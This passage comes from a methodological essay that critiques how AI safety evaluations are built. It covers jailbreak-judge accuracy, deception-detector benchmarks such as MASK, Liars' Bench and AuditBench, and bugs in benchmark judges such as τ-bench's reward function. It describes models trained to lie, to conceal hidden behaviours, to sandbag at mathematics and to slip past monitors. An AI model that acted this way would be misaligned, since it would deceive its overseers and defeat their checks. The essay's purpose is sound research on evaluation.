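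According to those people, 5,205 of the flagged outputs were harmless and 1,437 were harmful. (The published percentages for the two groups are reversed, but the researchers describe the most harmless ratings as the most common.) So only about 22% of StrongREJECT's reports were right. The people counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so an especially strict standard does not explain the low figure. The percentage would change with a different mix of models and methods.

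The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so guessing would score 50%. They report an average accuracy of 53% in one part of the paper and 57% in another. Accuracy varied with the model that wrote the outputs. On outputs from unmodified harmful requests, the judge from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, correctly classified 45% of one model's outputs and 58% of another's.

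A stricter or looser threshold for calling an output harmful would have made little difference. The probability that the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful output from Llama-3.1-8B above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the search methods, and guessing would give 0.5. This probability doesn't depend on the threshold.

The data in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are too narrow to support its conclusion that safety judges are barely better than chance in adversarial evaluations. The sample contains only outputs that had already passed StrongREJECT, so it leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge would classify correctly, much as the autopsy sample left out most of the true negatives. The four judges would probably score much better on all the outputs of a search.

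The results do apply to a second judge that has to confirm the first one's reports, and they are discouraging for that use. If the second judge is right 57% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs, its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.57/0.43, or about 1.3. That raises the probability that a flagged output is harmful from 22% to only 27%.

Consulting several judges did not help much either. On some requests, the judges almost always agreed but were usually wrong. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the outputs that all the others had misclassified. For three judges, it was 17–30%, compared with 51–59% overall. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, the two figures should have been about the same for each judge, provided that it was equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs. A shared tendency to flag too much could explain part of the gap, but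 it would also make the judges confirm each other's false positives.

These errors can change which search method looks best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. The correction is better than none, but it needs human labels for each method and does not account for harmful outputs that the judge missed.

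The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, at least one of five will be harmful 71% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to requests the model never complied with. In the 50-attempt example, the evaluator could collect any number of flagged outputs without finding a harmful one, so a person would still have to read them.

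It is less clear whether searches get better at fooling judges as they progress. People's harmfulness ratings stayed roughly flat during optimisation, which suggests that further searching did not make the outputs more harmful. But the judges' scores did not rise consistently either, though we would expect them to if the searches were getting better at fooling the judges. Keeping only the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged may also have hidden a change, because it removed most of the refusals from the early stages.

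One proposed improvement is an example of double dipping. The researchers ranked the 100 requests by how accurately the judges classified the outputs for each one, kept the top 41 for a new benchmark, and reported that average accuracy rose to 70%. Some of the increase is probably luck, because they measured accuracy on the same labels they used to choose the requests. New outputs and labels for the 41 requests would show how much of the increase is real.

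Judges also miss harmful outputs. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as the style of an output could raise a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Some judges classified every harmful output as safe when the outputs were designed to deceive them. A low reported success rate can therefore give a false impression of safety.

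### Whether a judge inside the search is unavoidable

Nobody can read 10,000 attempts at every request, so it makes sense to use an automatic judge to find promising outputs during the search. That doesn't justify using its verdict as the final score. If people read the 64 flagged outputs in the invented example, they will report no successes. The judge's false positives will have wasted some of their time without affecting the result.

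A program can also give the final score when there is something definite to check, such as whether the booking agent's claim about a flight matches the reservation. The search can then use a poor judge, because the judge only picks out suspicious replies.

The people who do the final scoring should not know which outputs the judge flagged. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the equivalent problem in medicine, where knowing that a test was positive may lead the person reading the reference scan to look harder for disease. Mixing in some unflagged outputs keeps the scorers from assuming that every output is suspect, and it can also reveal failures that the judge missed.

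Separate scoring can't restore failures that the search discarded. If the judge misses subtle propaganda, for example, the search may discard successful attempts and concentrate on requests that the judge assesses more accurately. The final count will contain only real failures, but it may be far below the number the model produced. An evaluator can use those failures to show that a model is vulnerable, but a count of zero is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

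### Overfitting and training on test data

Circular selection is easy to confuse with overfitting or training on test data, but it can happen without any training. *Overfitting* means fitting a model so closely to its training data that it learns the noise as well as any real pattern. Training on test data means that the model has already seen the cases it is later scored on. In the 50-attempt example, nobody trains the judge or the model during the search, and no attempt uses the results of another. The evaluator gets a false result just by keeping the attempts that the judge flags.

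In the brain-imaging demonstration, the researchers mistakenly used both the odd-numbered and even-numbered runs to choose the voxels. Checking for training on test data would not have caught this error either, because they trained the classifier only on the odd-numbered runs and tested it only on the even-numbered ones. A benchmark can have the same flaw if its creators use a detector to select cases from the whole collection, then divide them into training and test sets.

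Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that selecting voxels amounts to giving each one a weight of 1 or 0, and that these weights can fit noise just as a classifier's can. A search that keeps adjusting its prompts to raise a judge's score can similarly overfit to the judge, by settling on prompts that the judge mistakenly scores too high.

Held-out data may not expose a search that has overfitted to its judge. They usually expose overfitting because noise in the new data differs from noise in the old, but a judge can make the same mistakes on both. If the judge mistakes confident nonsense for dangerous instructions, prompts that produce confident nonsense will also score well on requests that the search never used. Only a person who reads the outputs, or a judge that doesn't share the mistake, would reveal that they are harmless.

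## Benchmarks for detectors built from induced behaviour

To measure how well a detector spots lies, an evaluator needs correctly labelled examples of a model lying and of the same model being honest. Ordinary use supplies few clear lies, since a false statement in a transcript may be a mistake, a misread instruction or a piece of fiction. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, add that current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all. Detector builders therefore create examples by telling a model to lie, putting it under pressure or fine-tuning it to hide something.

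When the method that induced an example also supplies its label, the benchmark scores a detector on whether it agrees with that method. This may differ from whether the detector recognises the behaviour.

### What a label records

Suppose a developer wants to test a lie detector on the booking agent. The developer could label the transcripts in any of these ways:

- *By instruction.* The prompt tells the agent to say that the flight has changed, whatever happens, and the developer labels every transcript "lie". The label records what the prompt said. The agent may have refused or told the truth anyway.
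- *By training.* The developer fine-tunes the agent on conversations that contain false confirmations and labels everything it then writes as a lie. The label records a training run. The agent may lie only sometimes, or may have learned to write "your flight has changed" after any request, regardless of what it knows.
- *By outcome.* The developer reads the transcripts and labels those in which the agent saw the old flight in the reservation and told the customer otherwise. The label records what the agent saw and said, so it is the best evidence of a lie, but it takes the most work.

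A developer can also combine these methods, using an instruction or a training run to produce the transcripts and the outcome to label them.

### A detector that recognises only the instruction

Suppose a benchmark has 100 transcripts labelled "lie", in which the prompt told the model to lie, and 100 ordinary transcripts labelled "honest". In 30 of the transcripts labelled "lie", the model did not lie. It refused in 12, told the truth in 10, and announced in the other 8 that it was about to say something false.

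One detector responds only to the instruction to lie. Another responds to lying itself, with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. The last row of this invented table adds 40 transcripts from outside the benchmark, in which the model lied without being instructed to.

| Transcripts | Number | Flagged by the instruction detector | Flagged by the lie detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Told to lie, lied | 70 | 70 | 63 |
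| Told to lie, did not lie | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Not told to lie, did not lie | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Not told to lie, lied (not in the benchmark) | 40 | 0 | 36 |

According to the benchmark's labels, the instruction detector has 100% recall and no false positives, while the lie detector has 66% recall. A developer would choose the instruction detector, which has learned nothing about lying and misses all 40 uninstructed lies.

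Correcting the 30 wrong labels leaves the instruction detector's recall at 100% and raises its false positive rate only to 23% (30 out of 130). Deleting the 30 transcripts would be worse, because every remaining transcript with the instruction would contain a lie and the detector would again look perfect. To expose it, the benchmark needs some transcripts that have the instruction but no lie, and others that have a lie but no instruction.

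Real benchmarks can contain the same shortcut. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) included debates in which the system prompt told the model to lie, and notes that these lies are trivial to detect for a monitor that sees everything, including the prompt. Hiding the prompt from the detector removes that clue, but models that follow such an instruction may also write in a recognisable way.

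### What makes a false statement deceptive

Some labels also cannot be decided from the outcome alone, because lying depends on what the model believed and deception depends on what it was trying to do. Smith and colleagues want detectors for *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They give several reasons why existing examples may not qualify.

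Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be producing a trained response. But a poker player who bluffs would act differently if they expected the other players to react differently. Evaluators can look for this difference by changing what the other party seems to know and checking whether the model adapts.

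The answer is often unclear without such a test. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. But it may have acquired only a habit of harsher wording, with no plan to conceal anything.

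Other examples may be fiction rather than deception. In a prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and has to answer the President's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing how it stood to attention before it assured the President that the documents were safe. The benchmark would label this reply dishonest, even though an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader.

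Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most of the models judged most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have prompted suspicious answers, though Gemini had given the novelistic details without being asked for them.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. After a MASK prompt, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect as telling it that it was Qwen, so the difference does not seem to come from obedience to system prompts in general. If the original prompt really changed Gemini's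 belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, and a benchmark that labelled it a lie would penalise a detector that correctly classified it as honest.

These case studies show that a label can be wrong even when the false statement is plain to see. They cover a few models, so they cannot show what share of existing labels is wrong.

### Asking for the belief separately

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, deal with belief by measuring it. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The procedure works as follows:

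1. A *pressure prompt* puts the model in a situation where honesty conflicts with another goal, such as protecting an employer's reputation.
2. Without the pressure, the evaluator asks the model about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, the evaluator adds two indirect questions.
3. A judge model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values.

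If the neutral answers agree with each other but the statement under pressure contradicts them, the program records a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, it records that the model has no belief, and if the model avoids the question under pressure, it records an evasion. The program doesn't use the true answer to classify the response, so a model that believes the poverty rate was 4% and says so under pressure counts as honest even though the figure is wrong.

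Among ten prominent models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. A model with no stable belief cannot count as lying, which favours weaker models. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, so this rule may explain part of the reported tendency of larger models to lie more.

Ren and colleagues checked the automatic labels by hand on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. A detector that matched the manual labels perfectly would therefore score only about 86% against the automatic ones. They also asked GPT-4o about its answers in a way meant to take it out of its role, and its admissions agreed with the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is good evidence that the model recognised the contradiction, but weak evidence that it intended to deceive, because a model that was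 only playing a role could make the same admissions afterwards. Ren and colleagues say that they built this intention into the scenarios and did not check it separately.

The procedure also assumes that a model keeps its belief when the prompt changes. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided prompts that claim new evidence for a false statement. They also tried to exclude obvious role-play, though the secret service example suggests they did not always succeed. That example comes from a group of prompts that state the relevant facts. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes, MASK has no separate belief questions for this group, so the label depends on the model accepting the prompt's story as real.

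MASK is therefore better suited to its original purpose, measuring how often models contradict themselves under pressure, than to providing ground truth for individual lies. Smith and colleagues recognise this distinction but note that other researchers have used MASK to evaluate deception detectors.

### Whether detectors recognise other kinds of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, even if the model does not intend to mislead. According to Smith and colleagues, its examples vary in what the belief is about and in the model's reason for lying. Evaluators can therefore test whether a detector that recognises one kind of lie also recognises others. Hopkins and colleagues summarise the main result as a failure to generalise across types of lie.

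One of its settings, Harm Pressure, shows how an outcome label can be wrong. In an early version, the prompt contained a multiple-choice biology question, a statement that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. If the model knew the answer but gave a different one, the benchmark labelled the response a lie.

When Smith and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, so it was hardly trying to fool the user. It may have given the wrong letter as a compromise between refusing and following the instruction. Smith and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently, and Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) also reports noisy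 labels in this setting.

Hopkins and colleagues examined whether detectors fail on new kinds of lie because they are trained on lies the tested model would not write itself. They collected about 200,000 examples that models had produced in 12 settings, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify whether they had lied. They measured the probability that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. Fine-tuning raised this probability from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but it reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than the original model with a suitable prompt.

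Detectors did better on new lies that resembled the ones they were trained on. Training a detector on models that falsely denied being skilled with text-based pictures helped it catch models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned the surface features of each setting. They also suggest that some labelled lies may have been reflexes or changed beliefs, in which case the detectors learned from wrong labels.

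The researchers first labelled answers as lies based on signs such as a change of answer after a user expressed an opinion. This counted random changes as *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, whenever the new answer matched the user's view. Evaluators who rely on one reference run make the same mistake. About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information about each one. GPT-5's labels matched a human annotator's on 60–100% of examples, depending on the category, but each category had ten examples or fewer. The new labels are probably better, but by an unknown amount.

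Errors like these matter more as researchers work harder to match the labels. In July 2026, according to EleutherAI, 19 teams spent a month competing to build the best lie detector, with a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench. A detector can score well on a leaderboard by using anything that predicts the labels, including clues unrelated to lying.

### Models trained to hide a behaviour

Detectors of hidden behaviour assess a whole model instead of one statement. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trains Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An auditor then has to identify the behaviour.

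Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by two methods. In *transcript distillation*, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a method that only demonstrated good concealment or a tougher one, KTO, that also penalised confessions. Training each of the 14 behaviours with all four combinations of methods produced 56 models.

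Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether the training had worked. For each model, they generated 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 10. They compared the share of replies scoring at least 5 with the share for the untrained Llama. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained one. This is evidence that a model has the trait, but not that any particular reply shows it.

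The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged at least one of them to be right. Running the auditor on an untrained model would show how often ten guesses include the right behaviour by chance. The table shows the auditor's success rate with some of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested.

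| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the start of a reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

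Results depended strongly on how the models were made, which the average ranking does not show. With the raw-text tool, the auditor succeeded on 87% of document-trained models given the milder concealment training and 83% of those given KTO. The three best tools brought modest gains on transcript-trained models, and these largely disappeared with KTO. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on document-trained models given the milder training, but hardly helped on transcript-trained ones.

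The raw-text tool may therefore partly detect how the behaviour was induced. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's behaviour can reproduce similar text when prompted to continue a document, but a hidden behaviour that arose in some other way might leave no such text. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training methods because they were worried about this dependence. Several tools would have looked much more useful on a benchmark with only document-trained models.

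Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 models to develop their tools, and the published results include behaviours from that group. This may have slightly raised the scores of the tools they refined most.

### The difficulty of proving a hidden belief

An auditor in AuditBench only has to find a trait, but testing a lie detector requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found only limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. The models' creators had usually confirmed that the behaviour occurred, which was enough for testing audits but not lie detectors.

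Asking the model does not reliably confirm the belief. The untrained Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to hidden goals, concealment training or gaming evaluations on 17–27% of yes-or-no questions. Sheshadri and colleagues treat early confessions as evidence that their models knew about their own behaviours. They count a confession only if the model describes the actual behaviour, so the false yes-or-no answers do not refute their claim. However, a model trained on documents could give that description by repeating what it had read.

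Cooney and colleagues identify a circularity in all such tests. To show that a model is lying, a benchmark's creators must show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore include only lies that somebody can detect in some setting, and the results will be biased towards detectable lies. Training the model to conceal its belief more thoroughly makes this worse, because it removes the behaviour that would have revealed the belief.

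To solve this, they trained 13 model organisms, built on two Qwen models, that reason openly in their chain of thought about what they are hiding but deny it in their answers. One group, for example, infers the user's gender and denies knowing it. They also checked the models on new tasks where the belief would affect the answer but no one asked about it. The gender models behaved as intended on 60–78% of these prompts. A model trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

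They then compared four detectors on prompted and trained lies. For prompted lies, they used trivia questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The scores are median balanced accuracies, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Trained lies |
|---|---:|
| Judge that reads the chain of thought | 0.82 |
| Probe that follows up with "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Probe developed at Apollo Research | 0.52 |
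| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The three detectors in the lower rows scored 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies, so an evaluator who tested only those lies would have expected all three to work on trained lies too.

The fall has more than one cause. When Cooney and colleagues used only a prompt to make a model conceal the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still failed, so this type of lie was difficult for them even without training. The "did you lie?" probe worked on the prompted version and failed only on the trained one, which is good evidence that fine-tuning affected it. The judge's success is harder to interpret, because Cooney and colleagues selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief and then tested a judge that reads the reasoning. They acknowledge that this favours the judge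 "almost by construction".

Smith and colleagues raise a similar objection to any benchmark that takes its labels from the chain of thought. An explicit plan to deceive is unusually clear evidence of deception, but if evaluators treat the absence of a plan as evidence of honesty, they will label every deception without a written plan as honest. A detector could then score perfectly just by recognising written plans.

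### Fault lists drawn from what the detector can see

A benchmark can favour a detector even when every label is correct, if its designers include only failures that the detector can already recognise. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tested software that detects errors in an agent's work, diagnoses them and chooses a repair. A component called the *verifier* checks the result before the software returns it.

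The main test injects seven "detectable" faults into 100 artificial tasks, including timeouts, missing tools and malformed replies. The self-repairing system completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for one that simply retried. A *silent failure* occurs when a system returns a wrong result without detecting a problem. The silent failure rate was 0.0% for every method, even a fixed workflow that had no means of repair and completed only 70.1% of tasks.

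This zero reflects the choice of faults, since every fault on the list produced an obvious signal that even the crudest system would notice. Removing the verifier left the self-repairing system's success rate at 99.3% in the runs with faults switched on, and it reduced the cost. A developer who saw only this test could reasonably have concluded that the verifier was a waste of money.

In a separate test, tools returned wrong but plausible results in the correct format:

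| System | Silent failures, detectable faults | Silent failures, plausible wrong results |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed workflow | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| Retry only | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Full replanning | 0.0% | 15.5% |
| Self-repair with verifier | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Self-repair without verifier | not reported | 17.6% |

Without the verifier, the self-repairing system did no better than the fixed workflow. For every method without a verifier, successes and silent failures add up to 100%, so none of them caught any wrong result that made a task fail.

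The verifier's perfect score is also circular. Suresh Babu and Agrawal define a plausible wrong result as one that violates the task's success criterion, and their verifier checks results against the same criterion. A verifier in real use would not have access to the standard that decides whether it was right. They rightly describe the result as specific to their controlled setting. In a small trial with a live model, removing the verifier lowered success from 30 of 30 runs to 29 of 30, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

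An overall recall figure always depends on the mix of faults. If a share w of failures produce an obvious signal, and the detector's recall is r₁ on those and r₂ on the rest, then

overall recall = w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂

A detector that catches every obvious failure and no others has 100% recall when w = 1 and 40% when w = 0.4. If a benchmark reports r₁ and r₂ separately, readers can apply their own estimate of w. The benchmark should also take some of its faults from incident reports or from people who don't know how the detector works, because designers who do know may leave out faults it can't detect.

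### The case for induced data

Induced behaviour makes up for the shortage of natural cases and lets researchers compare methods on the same cases. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared techniques on a varied set of dishonest models and found that the best ones involved fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty. Such a comparison can still be valid when some labels are wrong, if the errors do not favour one technique.

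A detector may also be useful without recognising lies as such. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that a detector could justify confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak one, that it could be one tool among many in an audit. A signal that tends to accompany misbehaviour is enough for the weak hope. They tested four detectors on prompted lies across 31 models of very different sizes, and all four did better on more capable models. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, but object that nobody can yet test this.

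The defenders' case would be stronger if detectors worked on behaviour induced in different ways. A developer could train a detector on instructed lies and test it on lies that arose from pressure or fine-tuning, with honest answers included under each condition. A detector that had learned only to recognise the instruction would fail. Success would rule out shortcuts that depend on one way of producing lies, though it would not prove that the detector recognises every lie.

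Agents offer better evidence of belief than conversations do, because their actions can contradict their words. If the booking agent reads the old flight in the reservation, offers the seat on the new flight to another customer, and tells the first customer that the change went through, offering the seat is evidence that it knew the change had failed. Smith and colleagues consider such settings promising but warn that reflexes and confusion can produce similar behaviour there too.

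Even a small set of natural cases would help, if people labelled them without seeing the detector's verdicts. If a detector caught 45 of 50 natural lies, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 78% to 97%. That is too wide to rank two good detectors, but narrow enough to reveal a collapse like the one Cooney and colleagues found on trained lies. The set would also need honest transcripts, including some with false statements that the model believed.

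## Testing the judge itself

A judge that is separate from the fault injector can still be wrong. A second judge could check the first, but it would also make mistakes, as would people labelling a sample of runs. Every check therefore seems to need another check, without end.

Programmers also have to test their tests, and their methods can find a faulty judge without an endless series of judges checking one another. They can run the judge on cases with known answers, check that it behaves consistently, and break it on purpose to see whether their checks detect the fault. Chen applied all three methods in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (October 2026) to the judge in τ-bench, the set of customer-service tasks from which He and colleagues adapted the booking case.

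### Known-answer controls

Chen uses three kinds of known-answer control. For a task like the booking, they would work as follows:

- *A run that accomplishes nothing must fail.* The agent says goodbye without changing the reservation. In a second version, it says everything the task requires but still doesn't make the change.
- *The reference solution must pass.* The evaluator carries out the correct update and gives the correct reply.
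- *An accepted variant must pass.* If the reply has to include a price of $1,250, "1250" should also count.

The first control detects a judge that passes everything, the second detects one that rejects everything, and the third detects one that compares text too literally.

The correct verdict on a control follows from how the evaluator built it, so no other judge has to supply the verdict, though the evaluator can still get it wrong. If a customer asks for something that the airline's policy forbids, the reservation should stay as it is, and a run that does nothing may deserve to pass the database check. A do-nothing run should therefore be used as a failing control only on tasks that require a change. In tests for misconduct, the judge should find no violation in a run that does nothing. The scorer that counted an empty `ranking.json` against o1 would have failed this control.

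A few controls can reveal a gross defect but not a small error rate. A judge that is wrong on a random 2% of cases would get three controls right 94% of the time. An evaluator would need 149 controls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

### Invariants

An *invariant* is a property that must hold whatever the correct verdict is, so an evaluator can check it on runs that nobody has labelled. Suppose a judge J reads the database in state s, returns the verdict J(s) and leaves the database in state s′. Two of Chen's five invariants require that

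s′ = s and J(s′) = J(s)

In other words, calling the judge must not change the state it grades, and a second call must agree with the first. The other three are:

- The verdict must not depend on the order in which the evaluator scores the runs.
- If an error interrupts the judge, it must restore the database and report the error.
- After the last step of a session, the database must still be as the agent left it, and the record must contain no extra actions.

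Evaluators need controls as well as invariants, because a judge that passes every run without touching the database can satisfy all five invariants. They still need the invariants, because a judge can corrupt the database after reaching its verdict and give the right answer on every control, if the evaluator calls it only once per run. The judge in τ-bench had this defect.

### A judge that graded the reference solution

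τ-bench's judge is a *reward function*. It checks that the agent's replies contain certain text and that the final database matches the one the correct actions would have produced. To compare the databases, it computes a *hash* of each, which is a short code that almost certainly differs if the contents differ. The comparison has four steps:

1. Compute the hash of the database as the agent left it.
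2. Reset the database to its original contents.
3. Carry out the reference solution and compute the hash of the result.
4. Compare the two hashes.

The function then returns the correct verdict but leaves the reference solution in the database. τ-bench's own runner uses that verdict and never reads the database again, so the defect does not affect it.

Chen's harness, the software that ran the agents and recorded their results, scored each run separately after the session had ended. The reward function had already run once by then, so the second scoring compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check. Chen describes this as an integration failure, in which τ-bench's code had the unsafe side effect and Chen's own harness scored the run a second time.

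Chen had recorded 4,320 runs by four agents on 30 retail tasks. Chen could not repeat them because the provider offered neither a fixed random seed nor fixed model versions, so Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database and compared the result with the reference solution.

The replay is also a judge, and Chen tested it in two ways. In 137 runs, the agent reached the step limit and the defective code never ran, so the original labels were correct. The replay reproduced all 137 labels. It also reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool results, character for character.

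After the correction, the number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The verdict changed from success to failure in 1,244 runs and never from failure to success. By the corrected labels, 1,491 runs had failed, and the original scoring had marked only 247 of them as failures, a recall of 17%.

| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate | Change in points |
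|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

The correction also changed which agents led. DeepSeek originally scored highest, but its 0.3-point lead over Qwen3.7-Plus could easily have been chance. On the corrected scores, Qwen3.7-Plus is 8.8 points ahead of DeepSeek (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6), and Qwen3.8-Max is 7.6 points ahead. The difference between these two Qwen models is too small to rank them. The defect hid failures, so it inflated DeepSeek's score more than theirs because DeepSeek had failed more often. These results come from only 30 tasks and one provider, so they are not a general ranking of the models, but they show that a defective judge can distort comparisons as well as inflate scores.

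A do-nothing control would have exposed the problem immediately, but only if Chen had scored it the way the harness scored real runs. A single direct call to the reward function would have returned the correct verdict and hidden the problem. Scoring a failed run twice would also have exposed it, because the second verdict would have been a pass.

The correction was possible only because the harness had kept every tool call. Chen also describes an audit in which Gao and Zhou checked whether the stored evidence supported each score. If the evidence supports a pass in P of N runs and is inconclusive in another U, they report a success rate between P/N and (P + U)/N. In 300 retail runs from τ³-bench, they found 24 in which the reward did not match the recorded actions.

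### Planting defects in the judge

*Mutation testing* measures how good a set of tests is by making small deliberate changes to a program and counting how many the tests detect. Chen did this to the judge, using 21 altered versions with seven kinds of defect. Each version ran on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and an artificial domain.

Altering a judge doesn't always change its behavior, so Chen compared the altered judges with the original on a set of probe cases to see whether there was anything to detect. The comparison showed a difference in 57 of the 63 combinations of version and setting and was inconclusive for the other six. The eight checks (five invariants and three kinds of control) detected 54 of the 57 and raised no false alarms on the repaired judge.

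| Defect in the judge | Combinations detected | Check that some detections depended on |
|---|---:|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | 9 of 9 | Do-nothing control |
| Restores the database only if no error occurs | 9 of 9 | Error invariant |
| Does not restore the record of actions | 9 of 9 | None |
| Gives verdicts that depend on scoring order | 9 of 9 | Order invariant |
| Passes runs that should fail | 6 of 9 | Do-nothing control |
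| Ignores the database | 7 of 7 | Do-nothing control |
| Compares text too literally | 5 of 5 | Accepted-variant control |

The do-nothing control was the most valuable check. Without it, 15 of the detections would have disappeared.

All three misses involve the same version, which suppresses errors that occur inside the judge. One invariant was supposed to find such problems by causing an error in the judge and examining what the judge did next. Because this version hid the error, the check recorded the case as "not applicable" and missed the defect. A safer check would report a problem whenever an error it deliberately caused did not appear.

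The retail and airline tasks use the same scoring code, and the three misses come from one altered version, so the 57 combinations are not independent tests and the result is closer to 20 detections out of 21. Chen also constructed every defect, including a copy of the τ-bench defect that Chen already knew about. Chen acknowledges that the detection rate applies to this set of defects and not to unknown ones.

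The method also failed to transfer to a second benchmark, AppWorld, which uses simulated apps. The reference-solution control needs the correct final state, but AppWorld creates that state only inside its own run loop, and Chen could not reconstruct it from the recorded calls. An error in the reconstruction made three of the 21 tasks set aside for the test look usable. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld. An outside evaluator can use these controls only if the benchmark provides a way to construct the correct final state.

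### Altered solutions and real runs in Gaia2

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex judge. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios in which an agent uses simulated phone apps, for example to reschedule a viewing after a friend replies. Its judge, the ARE Verifier, checks every action that changes something against a reference solution. It uses rules to compare exact details, such as an email's identifier, and a language model to compare flexible ones, such as the wording of a message. It also checks the order of the actions and, where relevant, their timing.

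The researchers altered the reference solutions in ways they knew would either keep them valid or make them invalid, then checked that the judge's verdicts matched. Each reference solution can therefore produce many controls with known answers. Froger and colleagues note that such tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, and that the altered solutions may not resemble what agents do.

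They therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared the ARE Verifier with a simpler judge, in which the same language model received all the agent's actions and the criteria at once. Here, a positive result means the judge accepted the run.

| Judge | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| ARE Verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

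These figures imply that about a third of the runs succeeded. The language model alone accepted roughly a third of the failed runs, and the ARE Verifier accepted only one or two of them.

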